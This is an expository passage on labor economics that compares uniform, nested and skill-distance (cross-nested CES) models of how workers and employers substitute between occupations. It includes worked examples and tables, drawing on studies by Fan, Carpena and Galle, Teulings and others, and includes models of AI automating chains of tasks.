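Estimates of σ can also mix employers' choices between occupations with customers' choices between products. A bank may use fewer clerks and more analysts, and customers may buy less banking and more of something else. *Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) uses data from 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010 to divide the change in the mix of jobs into shifts within industries and shifts between them. An elasticity estimated only from comparisons within industries misses the customers' choices, so a model of the whole economy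 needs a different σ.

Economists more often assume a range for λ, the elasticity between tasks, than estimate it. The value they assume affects more than the size of the result, as Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, machines get better at a task by learning from the data generated when it is done. If machines' abilities were fixed, a lower λ would raise wages, because the economy could not easily replace the tasks that people still do with other tasks. But a lower λ also means that people keep doing more of those tasks, which produces the data machines need to take over the tasks.

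The long-run result depends on how λ compares with 1/η, where η measures how strongly more data raises machines' productivity. With a fixed stock of capital, if λ is below 1/η, machines eventually take over almost all tasks, and wages rise, then level off. If λ is above 1/η, people can keep some tasks permanently, and wages grow without limit. When data from each task can help machines with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, machines take over almost all tasks regardless of λ. These results are theoretical, and Farboodi and colleagues do not estimate λ to establish which case applies.

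### Tasks done in chains

A CES formula lets producers use a little more of one task and a little less of another. Many kinds of work don't allow this. A data scientist has to fetch the data, analyze them and write the report, and a second report doesn't make up for a missing analysis. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that a firm needs every step in fixed proportions, which corresponds to a λ of zero.

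In this model, AI can do several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final result. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, only the person's time counts, and the firm repeats any attempt that fails. The AI succeeds nine times in ten at fetching data and at writing the report, but only six times in ten at the analysis, which takes a person 15 minutes. If the analysis is considered alone, a person should do it, because getting a correct one from the AI takes an average of 16.7 minutes of checking.

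If a person does the analysis, the firm has to check the data before it and the report after it. These checks take 22 minutes on average and the analysis takes 15, for a total of 37. If the AI does all three steps, they all succeed about 49 percent of the time, and checking takes 21 minutes. The firm therefore gives the analysis to the AI, even though the person does it better.

When firms automate adjacent tasks as a chain, exposure alone cannot predict how much work AI will take over. Two occupations may have the same share of tasks that AI could do, but if those tasks are adjacent in one and scattered in the other, AI will take over more of them in the first. Small improvements in AI may also change nothing until a longer chain becomes worth automating. The firm then automates several steps at once, so a constant elasticity cannot describe its response.

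Demirer and colleagues nevertheless show that, under additional assumptions, economy-wide production follows a CES formula. Firms with different workflows reach their thresholds at different times, so their sudden switches can add up to a smooth response. The economy-wide elasticity then partly reflects how much firms differ, so a value from one period may not hold after firms reorganize their work.

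To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with records of what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps from an industry body's descriptions of business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it also did. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer of those steps when they were more scattered. The findings fit the model, but some workflows may suit AI for reasons missing from the ratings, which would also make AI use similar across neighboring steps.

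### Workers who shift their time

Workers can also respond by shifting time between tasks within their own job. If software takes over an economist's expense reports, the economist has more time for research. Hampole and colleagues (2025) include this response in a model that Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) restate in *Technology and Labor Markets*. Tasks combine into an occupation's output with elasticity of substitution λ, occupations combine into an industry's output with elasticity σ, and machines substitute for workers within each task with elasticity m.

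Two numbers summarize how technology affects an occupation directly. The mean, M, is the average improvement in machines across its tasks. The concentration, C, is the variance of these improvements, which is zero if every task is equally affected. With θ for the response of employment to pay in the occupation, the direct effect is approximately

d ln L = θ · a · M + θ · c² · C / (2β)

The coefficient a has the same sign as σ − m, so the mean lowers employment when m is above σ, as in Carpena and Galle's formula. The coefficient c measures how far a task's pay falls behind that of other tasks when its machines improve. The parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means workers can shift time more easily. The second term is never negative.

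Suppose two occupations each have ten equally important tasks. In the first, the log price of machines falls by 0.10 for every task. In the second, it falls by 1.0, or 63 percent in price, for one task and stays the same for the others. The mean fall is 0.10 in both. With m at 2, σ at 1.34, λ at 0.5, θ at 3.12, β at 0.5 and machines making up 24 percent of costs, employment falls by 1.1 percent in the first occupation and hardly changes in the second. Counting only the share of work affected would miss this difference.

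Liu and colleagues attribute the offset partly to workers moving their time to other tasks, but the formula does not isolate that response. Easier movement also narrows the pay gaps between tasks, which reduces c. When β is 1, workers cannot shift time at all, yet the offset in the example grows from about 1.1 to 2.5 percent. This offset arises because a task whose pay doubles raises a worker's earnings by more than a task whose pay halves lowers them.

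Historical evidence supports the prediction about concentration, whatever the mechanism. Liu and colleagues compared the text of American patents with lists of each occupation's tasks in every decade from 1850 to 2010. A language model compiled the lists, which resemble official descriptions where those exist. Employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher mean exposure but, for a given mean, it grew faster where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. The pattern also holds among occupations within the same industry. It holds in most periods, but not between 1880 and 1920, when occupational definitions changed a good deal.

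Among people already working in an occupation, the benefit of concentration was especially large for the youngest. These are all relative effects.

### When occupations produce similar things

Fan's model includes neither chains nor time shifting. Distance affects only how workers move between occupations, and for employers σ is still the same for every pair of occupations.

A uniform elasticity of substitution, σ, misses how pay losses depend on which occupations are affected together. Suppose that σ is 3 between bookkeeping and accounting but 0.5 between office work and everything else, and that workers find all moves equally easy, with θ at 3.12. Suppose also that, at the old wages, employers want 20 percent fewer people in the affected jobs. If only bookkeepers are affected, their pay falls by 3.3 percent relative to accountants'. If both occupations are affected, their pay falls by 5.5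 percent relative to welders'. A uniform σ of 1.34 would give 4.5 percent in both cases.

Shocks that hit similar occupations together can cause larger wage losses even when workers move freely between dissimilar jobs. However, pass-through, the actual wage loss as a share of the loss if nobody moved, falls from 0.49 to 0.14 because the loss if nobody moved grows even more than the actual loss.

A researcher couldn't simply use the distances between occupations' skills to fill this gap. Cardiologists and radiologists share much of the same knowledge, but a heart operation can't replace a scan. Some occupations with similar skills need each other's output, as when accountants work from the books that bookkeepers prepare.

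Similar outputs also make it harder to interpret wage changes in neighboring occupations. If software makes bookkeeping cheaper, some customers may use it instead of an accountant, and accountants' pay then falls even if no bookkeeper changes jobs. In a model with a uniform σ, the likely explanation would be that displaced bookkeepers had moved into accounting. Employment data can help distinguish these explanations, because the number of accountants rises if bookkeepers move in and falls if customers leave.

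## What changes when occupations are sorted into nests?

The simplest way to make some moves easier than others is to sort occupations into groups, which economists call nests. A nested CES model puts each occupation in exactly one nest and has two levels of elasticity, usually a higher one within nests and a lower one between them. In the basic version, all pairs within a nest are equally close, and so are all pairs from different nests.

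Nests can describe the choices of employers or of workers. The earlier example, with a σ of 3 between bookkeeping and accounting and 0.5 between office work and everything else, described employers' choices. Labor economists used nests this way long before they applied them to automation.

### Education and age

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, combined 320 groups of workers into two, "college equivalents" and "high school equivalents", to explain the American college premium. A person with some college, for example, counted as 0.69 of a high school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate. This conversion treats workers within each of the two groups as perfect substitutes, which leaves only the elasticity between the groups to estimate.

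After allowing for a steady upward trend in college workers' relative pay, a 10 percent rise in their relative supply lowered that pay by about 7 percent. The inverse of this response is the elasticity of about 1.4 mentioned earlier. Taking two standard errors on either side of the estimated response gives elasticities from 1.0 to 2.4, and Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of an estimate from 25 yearly observations.

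Card and Lemieux (2000), in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?*, show that the college premium among American men rose from about 25 percent in the mid-1970s to 40 percent in 1998, almost entirely because of younger men. If workers of different ages were perfect substitutes, the premium would have changed in proportion at every age. Card and Lemieux therefore treated each education group as a nest of age groups. They first compared age groups to estimate the elasticity of substitution within a nest, at about 5. They then used this estimate to combine the age groups and estimate the elasticity between the two education groups, at about 2.5.

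With an elasticity of 5, if the ratio of graduates to non-graduates falls by 10 percent among the young but not in the workforce as a whole, the college premium for the young rises by about 2 percent. Educational attainment rose more slowly starting with the generations born in the early 1950s, while demand for graduates kept growing, so young graduates became relatively scarce.

People can't change their age, so in Card and Lemieux's model only employers adjust. Because people can change occupation, Fan and Carpena and Galle put the nests on the workers' side and keep a single elasticity of substitution, σ, for employers.

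### Workers who are good at similar jobs

In the uniform model, a worker's productivity in one occupation is independent of their productivity in another. In a nested model, productivities are correlated within a nest and independent between nests. The strength of the correlation is ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose bookkeeping and accounting are in the same nest, and we pick two workers at random. The better bookkeeper is also the better accountant half the time if ρ is 0, and almost nine times out of ten if ρ is 0.77.

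The employment shares follow from a small change to the formula for the uniform model. Let v stand for A · w^θ, which measured the attraction of an occupation in that model. Then

occupation's share of its nest = v^(1/(1−ρ)) / [sum of v^(1/(1−ρ)) over the nest]

nest's share of all workers = V / [sum of V over all nests]

where V = [sum of v^(1/(1−ρ)) over the nest]^(1−ρ). An occupation's total share is the product of the two. If ρ is 0, V is simply the sum of the v's and the model is uniform again.

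In terms of changes, with 1 and 2 as two occupations in the same nest, and N and M as two nests:

Within a nest: d ln (L₁ / L₂) = θ / (1−ρ) · d ln (w₁ / w₂)

Between nests: d ln (L_N / L_M) = θ · d ln (W_N / W_M)

Here L_N is employment in nest N and W_N is the nest's average wage. The reallocation elasticity is thus θ between nests and θ / (1−ρ) within them. When people are about equally good at the jobs in a nest, ρ is high and a small pay gap leads many of them to switch jobs within the nest.

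### Two cognitive and two manual occupations

Fan illustrates the structure with two cognitive and two manual occupations, each employing a quarter of all workers. We can think of the cognitive pair as bookkeepers and accountants, and the manual pair as welders and machinists. Let σ be 1.34 and θ be 1.10. In both nests, let ρ be 0.77, Fan's estimate for cognitive skills in a larger model. The elasticity within each nest is then 1.10 / (1 − 0.77), or about 4.8.

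In the nested model, if bookkeepers' pay falls by 1 percent, 2.7 percent of them leave. Of those who leave, 79 percent become accountants, about 10 percent become welders and about 10 percent become machinists. In a uniform model, a third of those who leave would move to each of the three occupations.

Now suppose bookkeepers and accountants both lose 20 percent of their tasks. Their pay falls equally, so they can gain only by moving into manual work, not by switching between the two occupations. The relevant elasticity is therefore θ. Office workers' pay falls by 20 / (1.34 + 1.10), or 8.2 percent, relative to manual workers', and pass-through is 1.34 / 2.44, or 0.55.

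If only bookkeepers lose tasks, their pay also falls relative to accountants', and many move to accounting. The relevant elasticity for this pay gap is 4.78, so bookkeepers' pay falls by 20 / (1.34 + 4.78), or 3.3 percent, relative to accountants'. Pass-through is 1.34 / 6.12, or 0.22.

With a uniform elasticity of 3.12, pass-through is 0.30 in both comparisons. The table shows the change in each occupation's wage, with total output fixed.

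| Wage change | Only bookkeepers lose tasks: nests | Only bookkeepers lose tasks: uniform | Both office jobs lose tasks: nests | Both office jobs lose tasks: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | −7.4% | −7.1% | −11.6% | −9.7% |
| Accountants | −4.1% | −2.6% | −11.6% | −9.7% |
| Welders and machinists | −1.7% | −2.6% | −3.4% | −5.2% |

The average fall in pay is the same with nests as without them, so the nests only change who bears it. When only bookkeepers lose tasks, their pay falls about as much in either model. With nests, they can enter accounting more easily, but manual work is harder to enter and the newcomers to accounting push down pay there. The main difference is the ripple effect on other workers, which falls mostly on accountants in the nested model and equally on everyone else in the uniform model. When bookkeepers and accountants both lose tasks, their pay falls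 more with nests.

In Carpena and Galle's simulations, better machines in one occupation lower relative pay in another occupation in the same nest when m, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, is above σ. When m is below σ, employers want more workers in the first occupation, which draws people out of the second and raises relative pay there too.

### Routine and non-routine work

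Carpena and Galle estimated both elasticities for the United States between 2000 and 2007. They used the same nine broad occupations as Caunedo and colleagues and sorted them into two nests. The routine nest contains sales, administrative services, precision production and machine operators. The non-routine nest contains managers, professionals, technicians, low-skill services, and mechanics and transport workers. They also divided workers into 270 groups by gender, education, age and region.

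Their method relies on comparing groups within the same occupation. Suppose the wage for administrative work changes equally for everyone, but one group's overall earnings fall relative to another's because its other jobs now pay less. Administrative work then becomes relatively more attractive to the first group, and its share of that group's employment rises relative to the other group's. The larger this response, the higher the elasticity. In symbols, with I for a group's average hourly earnings,

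d ln I = d ln w − d ln (occupation's share of nest) / (elasticity within nests) − d ln (nest's share) / θ

where both shares refer to that group's employment. An intercept for each occupation absorbs d ln w, so Carpena and Galle don't need to measure occupational wages.

An ordinary regression gives implausibly high elasticities, 16.6 between nests and 217 within them. If a group becomes better at a job, both its earnings and its employment in that job can rise, which hides the negative relationship in the formula. Carpena and Galle therefore used only the employment changes they could predict from each group's mix of jobs in 2000 and the national growth or decline of those jobs. For example, a group with many administrative workers loses more jobs when administrative work shrinks nationwide. These predictions are valid instruments if a group's starting mix of jobs is unrelated to later changes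 in its members' productivity in each job, after controlling for gender, education, age and region.

| Workers | Between nests, θ | Within nests | Strength of instruments (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.40 (1.13) | 5.27 (3.10) | 11.1 |
| Under 33 | 5.38 (2.13) | 4.74 (2.56) | 5.8 |
| 33 to 46 | 3.02 (1.99) | 3.55 (2.96) | 2.2 |
| Over 46 | 1.40 (0.36) | 2.90 (1.34) | 8.6 |

(Standard errors are in parentheses. Economists usually want an F of at least 10.)

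Carpena and Galle conclude that workers typically move more easily within nests than between them, and that mobility falls with age. The evidence for the decline with age is stronger. The regression coefficients behind the between-nest elasticities of the youngest and oldest workers differ by about 2.7 standard errors. But even for workers over 46, who have the most precise estimates, the coefficients imply 95 percent ranges that overlap a good deal: 0.9 to 2.7 for the between-nest elasticity and 1.5 to almost 40 for the within-nest elasticity.

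The age differences affect how much of a shock passes through to wages. Because talent raises output in this model, pass-through is σ / (σ + θ − 1) when machines are left out. With σ at 1.34, the pass-through of a shock to a whole nest would be 0.23 if everyone moved like workers under 33, and 0.77 if everyone moved like workers over 46.

Among workers under 33, the estimated elasticity between nests is slightly higher than the one within them, which would require a negative ρ, and the formulas above don't allow that. Carpena and Galle avoid the problem by assuming workers choose a nest before they learn how good they are at each job in it. Either elasticity can then be the larger one.

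The instruments are weak for all three age groups. Carpena and Galle also reversed the regression, making the nest's share the outcome, which gives the same elasticities. The F-statistic then rises to 15.5 for the youngest workers and 31.9 for the oldest, but falls to 1.8 for the middle group and 4.5 for all workers together. Weighting occupations by size changes the results little.

Carpena and Galle also checked whether their instruments predicted rising earnings from 1990 to 2000, in which case they might reflect long-run trends instead of new shocks. The within-nest instrument had almost no relationship with earnings in that decade. The between-nest instrument had a coefficient of −1.11 (standard error 0.67), compared with 0.95 (0.43) in the main period. Carpena and Galle argue that the lack of a positive relationship supports their method. But with a negative coefficient that large,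 groups with different jobs may still have been on different paths before 2000.

### Fan's test of nests

Fan tried two versions of nests on much more detailed data, which covered 306 occupations and their employment changes from 1980 to 2000. One version sorted occupations by sector and the other by main skill.

| Sorted by | Between nests, θ | Nest | ρ | Elasticity within nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
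| Sector | 2.67 (0.31) | Low-skill services | 0.26 (0.18) | 3.61 |
| | | High-skill services | 0 | 2.67 |
| | | Manufacturing | 0 | 2.67 |
| Main skill | 2.05 (0.28) | Cognitive | 0.30 (0.15) | 2.93 |
| | | Manual | 0 | 2.05 |
| | | Interpersonal | 0.45 (0.20) | 3.73 |

The zeros have no standard errors because Fan constrained those values to zero, the lowest ρ the model allows. In these nests, workers move to other occupations in the same nest no more readily than to occupations outside it.

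Fan concludes that nests add little, because most of the correlations are statistically insignificant and the elasticities between nests are close to the uniform estimate of 3.12. This describes the sector nests well but slightly understates the effect of the skill nests. The cognitive correlation is two standard errors from zero and the interpersonal one slightly more, and the elasticity between skill nests, 2.05, is about a third lower than 3.12. With σ at 1.34, a shock to a whole nest would pass through at 0.33 with sector nests and 0.40 with skill nests, compared with 0.30 in the uniform model. Sorting by skill therefore makes some difference, although pass-through is still well below the 0.55 that follows from a θ of 1.10.

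The zeros could also occur when some occupations are closer to each other than others. If similar occupations end up in different nests, many easy moves cross a boundary, which raises the estimated elasticity between nests and lowers ρ. Fan attributes the zeros to where the boundaries were drawn. But the test covers only two groupings, each with three large nests, so smaller nests might do better.

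### Why the two studies disagree

Carpena and Galle's estimates are closer to Fan's than their conclusions are. Their estimates for all workers imply a ρ of 1 − 3.40 / 5.27, or about 0.35, which lies between Fan's correlations of 0.30 for the cognitive nest and 0.45 for the interpersonal one. The 95 percent range for their elasticity between nests, from about 2.1 to 10, includes Fan's 2.67 and narrowly excludes 2.05. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to interpret imprecise results.

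Carpena and Galle's elasticity within nests also does not measure moves between similar jobs in the way that Fan's does. Their data has only nine broad occupations, so many such moves don't show up at all. Moves within the non-routine nest include those from mechanic to manager, which many people would find harder than a move from sales to management, even though that move crosses between nests.

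The shocks and periods differ too. Fan looks at how employment responded to wage changes caused by automation, which requires that exposure to automation be unrelated to other reasons workers entered or left an occupation. Carpena and Galle use every national shift between occupations over seven years, including shifts caused by trade. Workers have more time to adjust over Fan's 20 years, which should make those elasticities higher. The estimates between nests are lower, so the length of the period can't explain the gap by itself.

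Fan compares eight demographic groups but assumes they share the same θ and ρ. Carpena and Galle estimate separate elasticities by age and find large differences. The elasticities for all workers in either study may therefore hide much variation between people.

### Are the boundaries arbitrary?

Fan objects to nests mainly because most occupations don't belong in just one. By Fan's measure, the average occupation draws on 2.3 skills. A financial analyst's work is 75 percent cognitive and 20 percent interpersonal, but a nested model has to leave out one of the two. Sorting occupations by their largest skill would put textile machine operators, whose work is 52 percent cognitive and 47 percent manual, in the same nest as economists, whose work is 79 percent cognitive.

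The choice of nest boundaries can change the results a great deal. Bookkeepers are administrative workers, which puts them in Carpena and Galle's routine nest, while accountants normally count as managers or professionals, which puts them in the non-routine one. In the four-occupation example, we can follow this division by grouping bookkeepers with machinists and accountants with welders. If both office jobs lose 20 percent of their tasks, workers in each can now move easily to the unaffected occupation in their nest. Office workers' pay then falls by 3.3 percent relative to manual workers' instead of 8.2 percent, with the same technology and the same two elasticities.

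Estimating the elasticities with these nests would probably give a low ρ, because few bookkeepers become machinists. But the model would then be close to the uniform one, which gives a relative loss of 4.5 percent and still understates the harm.

Carpena and Galle defend their simpler structure as tractable and transparent. Readers can see from a list of nine occupations which ones share a nest. The two elasticities come from one regression with two instruments, and the method is simple enough to repeat for separate age groups. A measure of skill distance depends on choices that are harder to check, such as which job characteristics to include and how to weight them. The three skills that Fan uses capture 58 percent of the variation in those characteristics.

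These are good reasons to use nests when the boundary follows a real barrier and the shock falls mostly on one side of it. Exposure to language models doesn't closely follow Carpena and Galle's boundary. In the routine nest, administrative workers have an exposure score of 0.54 and machine operators 0.12. In the non-routine nest, technicians score 0.42 and managers 0.39, but mechanics and transport workers only 0.06. Each nest combines highly exposed office jobs with barely exposed manual jobs, and the estimates imply that workers over 33 can move between these jobs more easily than to the other nest. If technicians can't become mechanics that easily, the model understates how far AI could lower technicians' pay relative to mechanics'.

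## How can substitution be made to fall with distance between occupations?

In a basic nested model, two occupations either share a nest or they don't. Distance-based models allow degrees of closeness, so a technician can be near an engineer, further from a mechanic and further still from a cleaner. Economists call an elasticity that depends on this closeness a distance-dependent elasticity of substitution, or DIDES. Coen Teulings introduced the idea in a model where workers differ in only one respect.

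### Workers ranked by skill

Teulings (2002), in *Comparative Advantage, Relative Wages, and the Accumulation of Human Capital*, gives each worker a skill level s and each task a level of complexity c. A worker's output in a task is

exp(s · c)

A more skilled worker produces more in every task, and the advantage grows with the task's complexity. If one worker's skill s is 0.1 higher than another's, the first produces about 11 percent more when complexity c is 1 and 35 percent more when c is 3. If the first worker also costs 20 percent more, an employer hires the first for the complex task and the second for the simple one.

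In equilibrium, workers at each skill level do a continuous range of tasks, with less skilled workers doing the tasks below it and more skilled workers those above. If the wage for one skill level rises slightly, employers with tasks in the middle of its range keep their workers, because anyone else would still cost more for the same work. Employers with tasks at the lower edge switch to slightly less skilled workers, and those at the upper edge to slightly more skilled ones. The direct elasticity of substitution between this skill level and any non-adjacent level is zero, partly because Teulings assumes that tasks combine in fixed proportions (λ = 0).

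Wages at more distant skill levels still change, through a chain reaction. If more workers arrive at one skill level, they push some of their neighbors into adjacent tasks, and those neighbors push out others. Wages fall most for the skill level that grew, and the effect weakens with distance. Teulings plots an example in which skill runs from 0 to 1 and every skill level earns an equal share of total pay. The table shows what the formulas imply if the new workers' pay equals 1 percent of all wages.

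| Skill level of existing workers | Newcomers have skill 0.5 | Newcomers have skill 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.17% | −1.33% |
| 0.25 | +0.04% | −0.46% |
| 0.4 | −0.15% | −0.05% |
| 0.5 | −0.33% | +0.17% |
| 0.75 | +0.04% | +0.54% |
| 1 | +0.17% | +0.67% |

With a uniform elasticity, the newcomers would lower pay at their own skill level and raise it by the same percentage everywhere else. When substitution falls with distance, they also lower pay at nearby skill levels, and only workers far enough away in skill gain. The loss is four times as large at the bottom as in the middle, because the least skilled have neighbors only above them. Teulings uses this to help explain American wages in the 1980s. The falling minimum wage probably brought more of the least skilled into work, which would have lowered pay most at the bottom, with the effect shrinking further up.

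The model also gives a reason to distrust published elasticities between types of workers. If a researcher divides the same workforce into narrower and narrower skill levels, the elasticity between neighboring levels grows without limit, while those between all other levels stay at zero. The elasticity therefore depends on how coarse the categories are. Teulings recommends instead measuring how a change in the supply of one type affects everybody's wages, as in the table.

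A single ranking by skill is too simple for comparing occupations. In this model, wages always rise with skill, so two people who earn the same must have the same skill and be interchangeable, even if one is an electrician and the other a nurse.

### Occupations as regions on a map

*A Task-Based Theory of Occupations with Multidimensional Heterogeneity* (Ocampo, 2018) describes tasks and workers by several skills at once. With two skills, each task is a point on a graph, with its cognitive requirements on one axis and its manual requirements on the other, and each type of worker is a point on the same graph. Workers are less productive the further a task lies from their own skills, and a mismatch in one skill can reduce productivity more than a mismatch in another.

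Employers assign tasks to get the most output from the available workers. This divides the map into regions, and the tasks in each region form the occupation of one type of worker. Two types can replace each other directly only if their regions share a boundary, because either type could do the tasks along that boundary about equally well. If one type becomes more expensive, its region shrinks and neighboring types take over the tasks at its edge. A type has at most two neighbors on Teulings's ladder but can have many on a map.

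In this model, the people who lose work to a machine need not be the ones whose tasks it takes over. Ocampo estimated the model with American data and found that the most profitable tasks to automate are those with high manual requirements, such as the tasks of metal workers and industrial machine mechanics. But most of the workers who lose their jobs come from occupations that require no education, such as food preparation and building maintenance. After automation, employers reassign the remaining tasks to keep the more productive workers. Overall, 4.1 percent of workers lose their jobs. This figure partly reflects Ocampo's assumption that the economy needs a fixed number of working hours, so any hour that a robot takes over leaves somebody idle.

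In both models, distance affects employers' choices among workers, but workers don't choose their occupations and face no switching costs. To use the map, a researcher must also know where every task lies and how productive each type of worker would be at it, which is difficult with hundreds of occupations.

### Correlation functions

Distance can enter through workers' choices instead, with much less information. In the uniform model, the chance that a worker could earn no more than u in any occupation was exp(−Φ · u^(−θ)). Φ was simply the sum of v = A · w^θ over all occupations, because workers' productivity scores were independent. If the scores are correlated, a *correlation function*, F, takes the place of the sum:

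Φ = F(v₁, v₂, v₃, …)

Suppose there are two occupations and v is 1 for both. If workers' talents for the two are independent, F is 2. If every worker is equally good at both, the second occupation gives workers no new opportunity and F is 1. With the nested formula and a ρ of 0.77, F is 1.17, so the second occupation adds about a sixth as much to F as an unrelated one would.

F can take many forms, but it has to meet four conditions:

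1. If v is 1 for one occupation and zero for the rest, F is 1.
2. Doubling every v doubles F.
3. F grows without limit if any v does.
4. Its derivatives alternate in sign. A higher v₁ raises F, but it never makes F more sensitive to v₂, so a raise in one occupation can't draw more people into another.

An occupation's share of employment is then

π₁ = v₁ · F₁ / F

where F₁ is the rise in F for each unit rise in v₁. When F is a plain sum, F₁ is 1 and the formula is the one from the uniform model. When other occupations are close substitutes, F₁ is smaller, and it changes as their wages change. That is how the model escapes the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

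The economist Daniel McFadden used functions like this in the 1970s to study how people choose one of several options. Lind and Ramondo (2023), in *Trade with Correlation*, applied them to international trade. In their model, buyers choose the cheapest supplier of each good, much as workers choose the best-paid job. Countries with similar technology tend to be good at making the same things, so buyers can easily switch between them. In a 2018 version, Lind and Ramondo found that the correlation is lower between countries further apart. In a 2021 draft, they estimated that a 50 percent American tariff on China would cost the United States twice as much as in a model with independent sectors. China is especially strong in complex manufactured goods, for which American buyers have few similar suppliers.

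F is hard to choose because the four conditions have little economic content. Lind and Ramondo prove that a sum of nests can approximate any correlation function as closely as desired if there are enough nests and each country can belong to several. This is the cross-nested CES, which Fan uses for occupations.

### Occupations that draw on several skills

In Fan's model, the nests are three skills: cognitive, manual and interpersonal. Each occupation draws on all three in proportions ω that add up to 1. For economists, the proportions are 0.79, 0.07 and 0.14. Fan measures them from official job descriptions, so they are known before estimation.

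The correlation function follows in three steps:

1. For each skill, a worker has a separate score in every occupation. The scores for one skill are correlated across occupations, and each skill has its own ρ.
2. A skill is more useful in some occupations than in others, which scales the scores up or down. In any occupation, the worker relies on whichever skill makes them most productive there.
3. Scores for different skills are independent. The chance that a worker could earn no more than u anywhere is therefore the product of the chances for each skill. Multiplying the exponentials adds up their exponents.

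The result is

F = sum over skills of [ sum over occupations of (ω · v)^(1/(1−ρ)) ]^(1−ρ)

The inner part splits an occupation's attraction v among the three skills according to ω. The expression in square brackets applies the nested formula to each skill separately, and the outer sum adds the three results. A financial analyst's job is therefore mostly in the cognitive nest but partly in the interpersonal one.

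From this we can work out how employment in occupation 1 responds when the wage in occupation 2 rises by 1 percent. With Fan's terms slightly rearranged, the cross-elasticity is

Θ₁₂ = −θ · π₂ − θ · sum over skills of [ ρ/(1−ρ) · g₁ · h₂ ]

The first term is the response in a uniform model, which depends only on the size of occupation 2. The second term adds the effect of shared skills, and it has three parts:

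- g₁ is the fraction of occupation 1's workers who rely on the skill.
- h₂ is occupation 2's share of all workers who rely on it.
- ρ/(1−ρ) measures how well the skill transfers. It is 0 if ρ is 0, 1 if ρ is 0.5 and 3.3 if ρ is 0.77.

The extra effect is therefore large only if many workers in occupation 1 use a skill, occupation 2 employs many of the people who use that skill, and the skill transfers well. Occupations are close when they employ people for the same skills, and the formula has no separate term for distance.

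The fraction g can differ from the measured proportion ω because people with strong cognitive scores gravitate toward the occupations that reward them most. In an occupation with an ω of 0.5 for cognitive skill, more or fewer than half of the workers may rely on that skill. The model calculates g from ω, ρ and employment.

### A worked example

Suppose two purely cognitive occupations each employ 2 percent of all workers, and half of all workers rely on cognitive skill. Let θ be 1.10 and ρ be 0.77. Everybody in occupation 1 uses cognitive skill, so g₁ is 1. Occupation 2 employs 2 out of every 50 cognitive workers, so h₂ is 0.04. The cross-elasticity is

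−1.10 · 0.02 − 1.10 · (3.35 · 1 · 0.04) = −0.17

For an occupation of the same size that uses no cognitive skill, only the first term remains, and the cross-elasticity is −0.02. A uniform model with θ at 3.12 gives −0.06 for both occupations, which understates the response to the similar one by almost two thirds and overstates the response to the unrelated one by a factor of nearly three.

The table extends the example, assuming that all cognitive workers are in purely cognitive occupations.

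| Change in employment in occupation 1 | Skill distance | Uniform, θ = 3.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage in a similar occupation rises by 1% | −0.17% | −0.06% |
| Wage in an unrelated occupation rises by 1% | −0.02% | −0.06% |
| Its own wage falls by 1% | −4.6% | −3.1% |
| Wages in all cognitive occupations fall by 1% | −0.55% | −1.6% |

If pay falls in occupation 1 alone, workers leave more readily than in the uniform model, and about 88 percent of them go to other cognitive occupations. If pay falls in all cognitive occupations, about an eighth as many leave as when it falls in occupation 1 alone. In the uniform model, about half as many leave.

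A nested model would give the same answers so far, but it would give different ones for mixed occupations. Suppose a third occupation also employs 2 percent of workers, but half of them rely on cognitive skill and half on manual skill. Suppose also that 30 percent of the whole workforce relies on manual skill and that ρ is 0.48, Fan's estimate. If pay rises by 1 percent in one of the purely cognitive occupations, employment in the mixed occupation falls by 0.10 percent. The same pay rise in a purely manual occupation of the same size reduces it by 0.06 percent. In a nested model, one of these two effects would be no stronger than the effect between unrelated occupations.

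### Uniform and nested models as special cases

If ρ is zero for every skill, the proportions ω drop out and the model becomes uniform, as the nested model does. If each occupation uses only one skill, every ω is 0 or 1 and the model becomes nested CES. With four equally large occupations, two cognitive and two manual, the formula above reproduces the earlier example in which 79 percent of departing bookkeepers become accountants.

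If all occupations use a single skill with a positive ρ, talents are equally correlated for every pair of occupations, and the model behaves exactly like a uniform one with an elasticity of θ/(1−ρ). Lind and Ramondo show the same for trade when all technologies are of one type. A uniform estimate of 3.12 could therefore come from independent talents with θ at 3.12, or from correlated talents with θ at 1.10 and ρ at about 0.65. Correlation changes which occupations people move to only if it is stronger between some occupations than between others.

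Basing substitution on skill distance greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. Fan's model calculates the roughly 90,000 responses between 300 occupations from four estimated parameters (θ and one ρ for each skill) and 900 proportions measured from job descriptions. A nested model with three nests also has four parameters to estimate, so the extra detail in Fan's model comes entirely from the job descriptions.

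The model has so few parameters that none is specific to a particular pair of occupations. If people move between two occupations more often than the skill proportions suggest, the model can't adjust for that pair without changing the responses of many others. Lind and Ramondo's proof also doesn't guarantee that three skills are enough. They derived their own nests from trade flows and needed seven to explain over 90 percent of the variation. The skills Fan uses come from descriptions of what jobs require, which may not capture the differences that matter most when people choose a new occupation.

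### What skill distance leaves out

The model assumes that a person's scores for different skills are independent. This is a problem if some skills tend to go together. People who are good at analysis, for example, may often be good at managing others too, without being any better at welding. Yet in Fan's model, a purely cognitive occupation is as far from a purely interpersonal one as from a purely manual one of the same size. General ability doesn't cause this problem, since it doesn't change how people compare jobs. Fan points out that the three skill measures are uncorrelated, in line with the assumption. But they are uncorrelated across occupations, and the talents could still be correlated across people.

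Distance is also the same in both directions. In Fan's formula, a 1 percent raise in occupation 2 draws as many people out of occupation 1 as a 1 percent raise in occupation 1 would draw out of occupation 2. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) object to this assumption, which most measures of skill distance share. They argue that salespeople and negotiators use similar skills, but negotiators need more of them, so moving from sales to negotiation is harder than moving back. They used a survey of 20,000 German employees to build a measure for 263 occupations that separates the skills a worker would have to learn from those that would go unused.

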